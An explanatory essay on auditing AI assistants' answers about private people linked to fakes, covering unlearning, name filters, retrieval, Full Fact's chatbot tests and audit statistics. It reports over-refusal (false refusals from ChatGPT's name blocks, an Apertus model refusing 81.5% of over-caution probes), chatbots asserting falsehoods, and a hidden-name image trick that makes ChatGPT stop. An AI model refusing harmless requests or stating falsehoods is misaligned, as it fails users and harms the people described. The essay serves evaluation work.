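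A stated threshold won't produce exactly the behaviour it describes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, without a stated threshold, Gemma 27B tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. When given a threshold, it adjusted, but it gave its own confidence only about two-thirds as much weight as the threshold. A model can also be confident for bad reasons, for example because five fake news sites agree. The threshold can therefore only supplement the rule's requirement for evidence.

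### Removing a person from the model

Instead of training a model to answer well, a developer could try to remove what it has learned about the person, which researchers call unlearning. Someone may request this under a legal right to erasure. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy techniques, distinguishes two kinds. Exact unlearning completely removes the influence of particular data, usually by dividing the training data into parts in advance so that only the affected part needs retraining. Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model, which takes less computation but is less complete.

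A model can still produce information that it seems to have unlearned. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) asked several families of models equivalent questions in different languages and scripts, and found that how much the models had unlearned varied substantially. A developer who removed the Assam homemaker's name and checked only in English might not notice that the model still produced it in an Indian language.

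It may be easier to keep personal details out of the model from the start. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed with Intelligence* (2025) describes a tool that masks names, phone numbers and email addresses in training data and is meant to distinguish a business address from a private person's contact details. Masking a private individual's name in stories about a hoax would prevent the model from learning the link between the person and the hoax, but it wouldn't affect pages the assistant later finds by searching.

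### Blocking a name

A name filter, like the one Microsoft used for the German court reporter, is much simpler. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traces ChatGPT's filter to 2023, when an Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely described him as having gone to prison for bribery he had exposed. By late 2024, users had found several names that made ChatGPT end the conversation with an error message. The same names caused no trouble in OpenAI's service for software developers, so the block was evidently separate from the model.

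One of the names was "David Mayer", which hundreds or thousands of people may share. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged it by mistake. Until OpenAI lifted the block, a teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reports that when a user changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, ChatGPT refused to acknowledge the new name. These are false refusals, which are refusals of requests that ChatGPT could have answered accurately and without harm. If 500 people share a name, users ask about each of them equally often, and a block is meant to protect one of them, at least 499 of every 500 refusals are false.

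The block also drew attention to the name. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* describes five threads on a conspiracy forum, where many people guessed that the block protected a member of a wealthy banking family. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that other names still triggered errors after OpenAI fixed that one. Ars Technica reports that someone hid the name in faint type in an image to make ChatGPT stop, and that a website could use the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages.

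A narrower filter could block a name only when it appears with a particular allegation. This would leave most other people with the same name unaffected, but a filter that blocked the mayor's name beside "bribery" would also block a sentence saying he exposed bribery. Filters are most useful where no correction is needed, as with requests for intimate images, or for a few hours while a developer fixes a defamatory answer.

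### Relying on retrieval

For most people tied to a fake, retrieval is a better source of facts than training. A developer doesn't need to retrain the model when a police force announces a finding, and the retrieved page can show which of several namesakes it concerns. Retrieval also avoids much of the problem with negation. Penman notes that models readily follow a warning when the document is in their context, even though they disregard the same warning in training. Thelwall concludes that models have little ability to identify retracted work unless they check online.

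This only works if the assistant searches and a debunking exists. Developers can help by training it to search before it answers any question about a private individual, even when it seems sure of the answer. They should also train it to keep to what it found. Otherwise, a user who insists that "everyone knows she did it" may persuade the assistant to abandon a correction it has just read, much as Slocum and colleagues got their model to drop facts from its prompt by challenging it. In a good training example, the user would object three times without evidence, and the assistant would be rewarded for politely giving the same answer each time. Another example would have the user produce a new court record and would reward the assistant for changing its mind.

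## Auditing the answers

An assistant's answers need checking however it was trained. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested whether an assistant's answers improve once a fact-check exists, an effect that any assistant with web search relies on.

### Full Fact's trial

From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters questioned chatbots about a false claim just before they published an article debunking it, and again after the article came out. The reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini. In the first five months, Full Fact counted 39 major errors. It didn't report how many answers it had collected, so the error rate is unknown.

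Some answers improved. Every model that had treated a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real corrected its answer. Grok and one Gemini model used the fact-checks to correct errors about a fake picture of burning ambulances and a false story about the commentator Katie Hopkins. But two Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of Earth as real, although Grok and a third Gemini model used the fact-check to change their answers. Grok also still treated an AI-generated protest video and a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real.

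Two of the errors show why a grader has to read the whole answer. Grok attributed an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact-check, it dropped the quotation but claimed he wasn't the mayor. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, then added a falsehood about King Charles.

When a chatbot's improved answer cites the new fact-check, the fact-check very probably caused the improvement. Otherwise the change could be due to chance or to a new version of the model. An auditor can test for these by asking each question several times on both occasions, and by repeating questions about old claims that have no new fact-check.

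### The companies' objections

OpenAI said Full Fact had not tested the typical ChatGPT experience. The charity had used the API, which lets other software send questions to a model. OpenAI also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos. Google said Full Fact had tested out-of-date models through a developer channel, and the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retried them. X did not reply.

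OpenAI's point about links is reasonable, though a model that can't open a link should tell the user. Google's retest is weak evidence of how its models answer on the first day of a rumour, because the company ran it after Full Fact contacted it about the results, when fact-checks were already online. Two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro also made errors.

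The complaint about the API has some support, but the difference may not favour the companies. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through both the API and the chat website. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. They switched web search off, or told Gemini not to use it, so their result doesn't show which route is more accurate when a chatbot has to find a recent fact-check.

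They also tried to make the API behave like the website by adding approximate copies of the websites' hidden instructions. Across the five systems they tried this on, the average size of the accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. An auditor who wants to know what users see therefore has to test the product they use, including search pages. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, while AI summaries above search results did worse.

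The product can also change during the audit. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), another audit of chatbots, warns that companies make many updates without announcing them, so two answers from a model with the same name may come from different versions.

### What existing tests cover

Full Fact has since built the benchmark it said it was developing. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026. For ten weeks, staff asked leading models the same questions every day and graded the answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

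Outdated answers are a serious risk for someone tied to a fake, because that person's situation can change in a day. But the questions ranged from simple facts to civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support, which is very different from asking about a stranger by name.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a test its developers ran before releasing the Swiss open model, to check whether it would defame private people. Testing in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, they asked about lawsuits that didn't exist and looked for biographies that identified a real person but got their life wrong. The model almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian, the language with the least training material. The paper gives no numbers for this test, and most of the answers about private people were refusals, so the test tells us little about whether the model could clear somebody's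 name.

### Designing the questions

A proper audit would vary five things. The first two are the link role, which has six values, and the form of the question, which has four, making 24 combinations.

The draft rule allows a brief unprompted mention only for the first 30 days after the debunking, so auditors could ask ten days, three months and several years afterwards. They would also need a separate test for the period before any debunking, when an assistant should not call the item real or fake.

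Testing in three languages would be a reasonable minimum: English, the language of the debunking, and one with almost no coverage of the case. The Serbian result suggests that an assistant could pass in the first two and fail in the third.

Auditors should test an assistant with search off, with search on, and with the debunking placed directly in the prompt. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a study in which models that relied on memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 at judging claims. They still performed poorly with web search, but carefully chosen evidence helped much more. If an assistant gives the correction only when the debunking is in the prompt, the search is probably at fault. If it fails even then, the model is not using the evidence it was given.

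Some of the test cases must involve genuine recordings, real convictions and disputed evidence, because otherwise an assistant could get a perfect score by declaring everyone innocent.

Each conversation should also continue after the first answer. An auditor might ask who the woman is, then ask for just her job and town, then claim to be a journalist who needs to contact her. In Sherman's test, Gemini named people-search sites only after it had refused to give an address, so an audit that stopped at the refusal would have missed the failure. Graders should count a name wherever it appears, including in a link, and record how much pressure the auditor needed to get it. In other conversations, the auditor should insist without evidence that the rumour is true, to see whether the assistant abandons its correction.

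### Five separate scores

Each kind of failure needs its own rate, measured only on questions where that failure is possible.

| Failure | What counts | Where to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| False assertion | Stating or implying something false about a person | All answers |
| Needless naming | Supplying a private individual's name or identifying details without good reason | Questions that don't name the person |
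| Unprompted mention | Raising the fake when the rule says to leave it out | Open name questions |
| Missing correction | Leaving a debunked allegation uncorrected | Questions that raise the allegation |
| False refusal | Declining a question the assistant could have answered accurately and without harm | Questions with a safe answer |

An assistant that refused every question would score perfectly on the first three rows and terribly on the last two. If a developer averaged the five rates, a drop in false assertions could hide a rise in refusals that left innocent people under suspicion.

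The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's yearly comparison of ten chatbots, refusals fell from 31% to zero between August 2024 and August 2025, while false answers rose from 18% to 35%. The share of answers that debunked the falsehood therefore rose from 51% to 65%. An auditor who counted only correct answers would conclude that the chatbots had improved, while one who counted only false answers would conclude that they had become nearly twice as bad.

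The smaller Apertus model changed in the opposite direction. During the later stages of its training, its average score across 37 benchmarks rose from 47.3 to 55.0, but its refusal rate on questions meant to reveal excessive caution also rose, from 3.6% to 81.5%. Anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the increase in refusals. *Apertus 1.5* cautions that a model may properly refuse some of those questions, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures.

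Separate scores have precedents. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union found at least one significant problem in 45% of more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). They also gave separate rates for problems with sourcing (31%), accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The toolkit they published with the study lists refusing a legitimate news question as a separate failure. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports this failure in Gemini, which often declined to answer in a test before the 2024 British election.

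A language model could do much of the grading. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) found that models can rate how sensitive a text is quite well, especially with a structured scale. But a name can be sensitive and still belong in the answer, as the federal agent's did in Minneapolis, so the grader also needs the rule and the facts of the case.

People should check every failure the grader flags. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers contain a false assertion, and the grader catches all 10 but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. There would be about 20 false alarms alongside the 10 real failures, so about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. People should also read a random sample of the answers that passed, since a grader can miss an accusation that is only implied.

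### What a clean result proves

Suppose an assistant makes no false assertions in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. If users asked a million such questions, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false statements about people. To be equally confident of no more than 100, auditors would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, because the upper limit on the rate after n such trials is roughly 3/n.

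Independence is hard to achieve. When Wang and colleagues repeated a question, both answers in a pair were right or both were wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the chat websites. Asking about the Missouri gun-shop owner 300 times would therefore reveal a lot about how an assistant treats him, but very little about how it treats anyone else.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions about each person and ρ, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the results for one person are. Suppose auditors ask ten questions about each of 30 people, and ρ is 0.8. The 300 trials then count as about 300/8.2, or 37, independent trials. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 8%, which would be 80,000 false statements in a million.

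The same clustering affects who gets hurt. A 1% failure rate could mean that the assistant has a small chance of giving a false answer about any person, or that it gives a false answer about one person in 100 every time. The second is much worse for that person, but the overall rate is the same in both cases. Auditors should therefore also report how many people had repeated failures.

Comparing two versions of an assistant takes more data than many developers might expect. They would need nearly 600 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 2%, using the usual 5% significance test.

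The full design has 648 combinations (24 × 3 × 3 × 3), so 300 trials of each would require 194,400 conversations. Auditors can instead spread a few thousand conversations across some of these combinations and use the same answers to estimate the effects of language, retrieval and time. They can save the largest samples for the most dangerous questions, such as whether a misidentified man committed a killing.

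### Real names and invented names

Independent trials require many different people. If those people are real, the test set is a file of several hundred names with a rumour beside each one. A leak would give harassers a list of targets, and if the file reached the web, future models could learn the associations the audit was meant to find. Even without a leak, running the test sends each name and allegation to a developer, which may store the conversation.

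Invented names avoid most of this. Auditors can write a false story and a debunking about a pharmacist who doesn't exist, put both in the prompt, choose the dates, and see whether the assistant words its correction well. They should also screen the names. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), an audit that used invented profiles, checked its names against the database Wikidata to exclude notable people, but acknowledged that they might still match private individuals. Because screening can miss such matches, auditors should keep the stories in the prompt and off the web.

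But questions about an invented pharmacist can't show whether a model repeats false associations from its training data when search is off, because that data contains nothing about her. Questions about public figures such as James Talarico can fill some of the gap without exposing anyone new. Public figures are a poor substitute for private people, though, because training data usually contains far more about them.

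Testing memory properly requires some real private individuals, and there are three ways to include them.

Auditors can get **consent** by asking people before testing their names, showing them the questions and letting them withdraw. People can also run the test themselves. Staufer and Morehouse built a tool, LMP2, that lets people examine what models associate with their own names, and studied its use with EU residents. But volunteers would probably differ from everyone else. Someone whose case was clearly debunked and who has already spoken to reporters is more likely to agree than someone who changed jobs to escape the story. The invitation itself may also be upsetting. And if only 40 people agreed and auditors asked one question about each, the true failure rate could still be about 7% even if no answer failed.

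With **restricted access**, a trusted body holds the names and publishes only the totals. This could cover more people, but its main ethical weakness is that some of them won't have been asked for permission. It also conflicts with good scientific practice. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (2025) argues for tests that others can inspect and repeat, and Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* promises to publish its results in full. Auditors could publish the method, the grading instructions and all the invented cases, and let a second vetted team rerun the secret part. Secrecy does help accuracy, because developers can't train a model on the answers.

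In **complaint-driven testing**, auditors use only the names of people who have reported a false answer, such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT described as a murderer. This method can't measure how often an assistant fails, because most people never learn what it tells strangers about them. A developer can also satisfy a complainant by blocking their name, as Microsoft did for the German court reporter, without fixing the underlying fault.

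An audit should probably use invented people for most tests, a smaller group of volunteers to test what the assistant remembers about real people, and complaints as a permanent check. After fixing an answer about someone, the developer should ask the same question again after every update, if that person agrees. Restricted lists of people who haven't consented are harder to justify, and nobody should put a victim of fabricated intimate images on one. Invented cases can test whether an assistant refuses to identify such a victim, though not whether it remembers a real victim's name.

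### Who could run it

Developers are in the best position to run the audit, but they also have the most to gain from a flattering result. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) notes that a company's own auditors can probably send questions to its chatbot automatically, while outsiders and individual users may not be able to. It suggests that outsiders with no better option test a copy of the chatbot built on the same model. Wang and colleagues' added instructions did not close the accuracy gap, which suggests that such a copy could mislead.

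Outsiders who test the real website face practical limits. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 questions in three hours to avoid overloading the companies' systems. At that pace, 30,000 trials would take 25 days of continuous testing. They also warn that a website's terms of service may prohibit automated questions, even for research.

Fact-checkers would be good at judging the answers, since they already have the evidence and know how cases change. University researchers could handle the sampling, and a data protection regulator would be a natural choice to keep the volunteers' names and deal with complaints. The group running the audit should not depend on the developer for funding or need the developer's permission to publish.

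Developers would need to let auditors run automated tests on the actual product, and promise not to keep the questions or train on them. For each answer, they should disclose the model version, whether the assistant searched, and which pages it read. They should also disclose the hidden instructions and any filter that blocks particular names, because a filter covering only the test names could make an assistant look safer than it is. Auditors should see the list of blocked names in confidence, since publishing it would draw attention to the people on it.

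Auditors also need to know roughly how often users ask about private people and how they word their questions. An audit that uses equal numbers of each kind of question can compare failures, but it can't show how many people an assistant harms if most real users ask only one kind. Developers could share these totals without revealing anyone's conversations.
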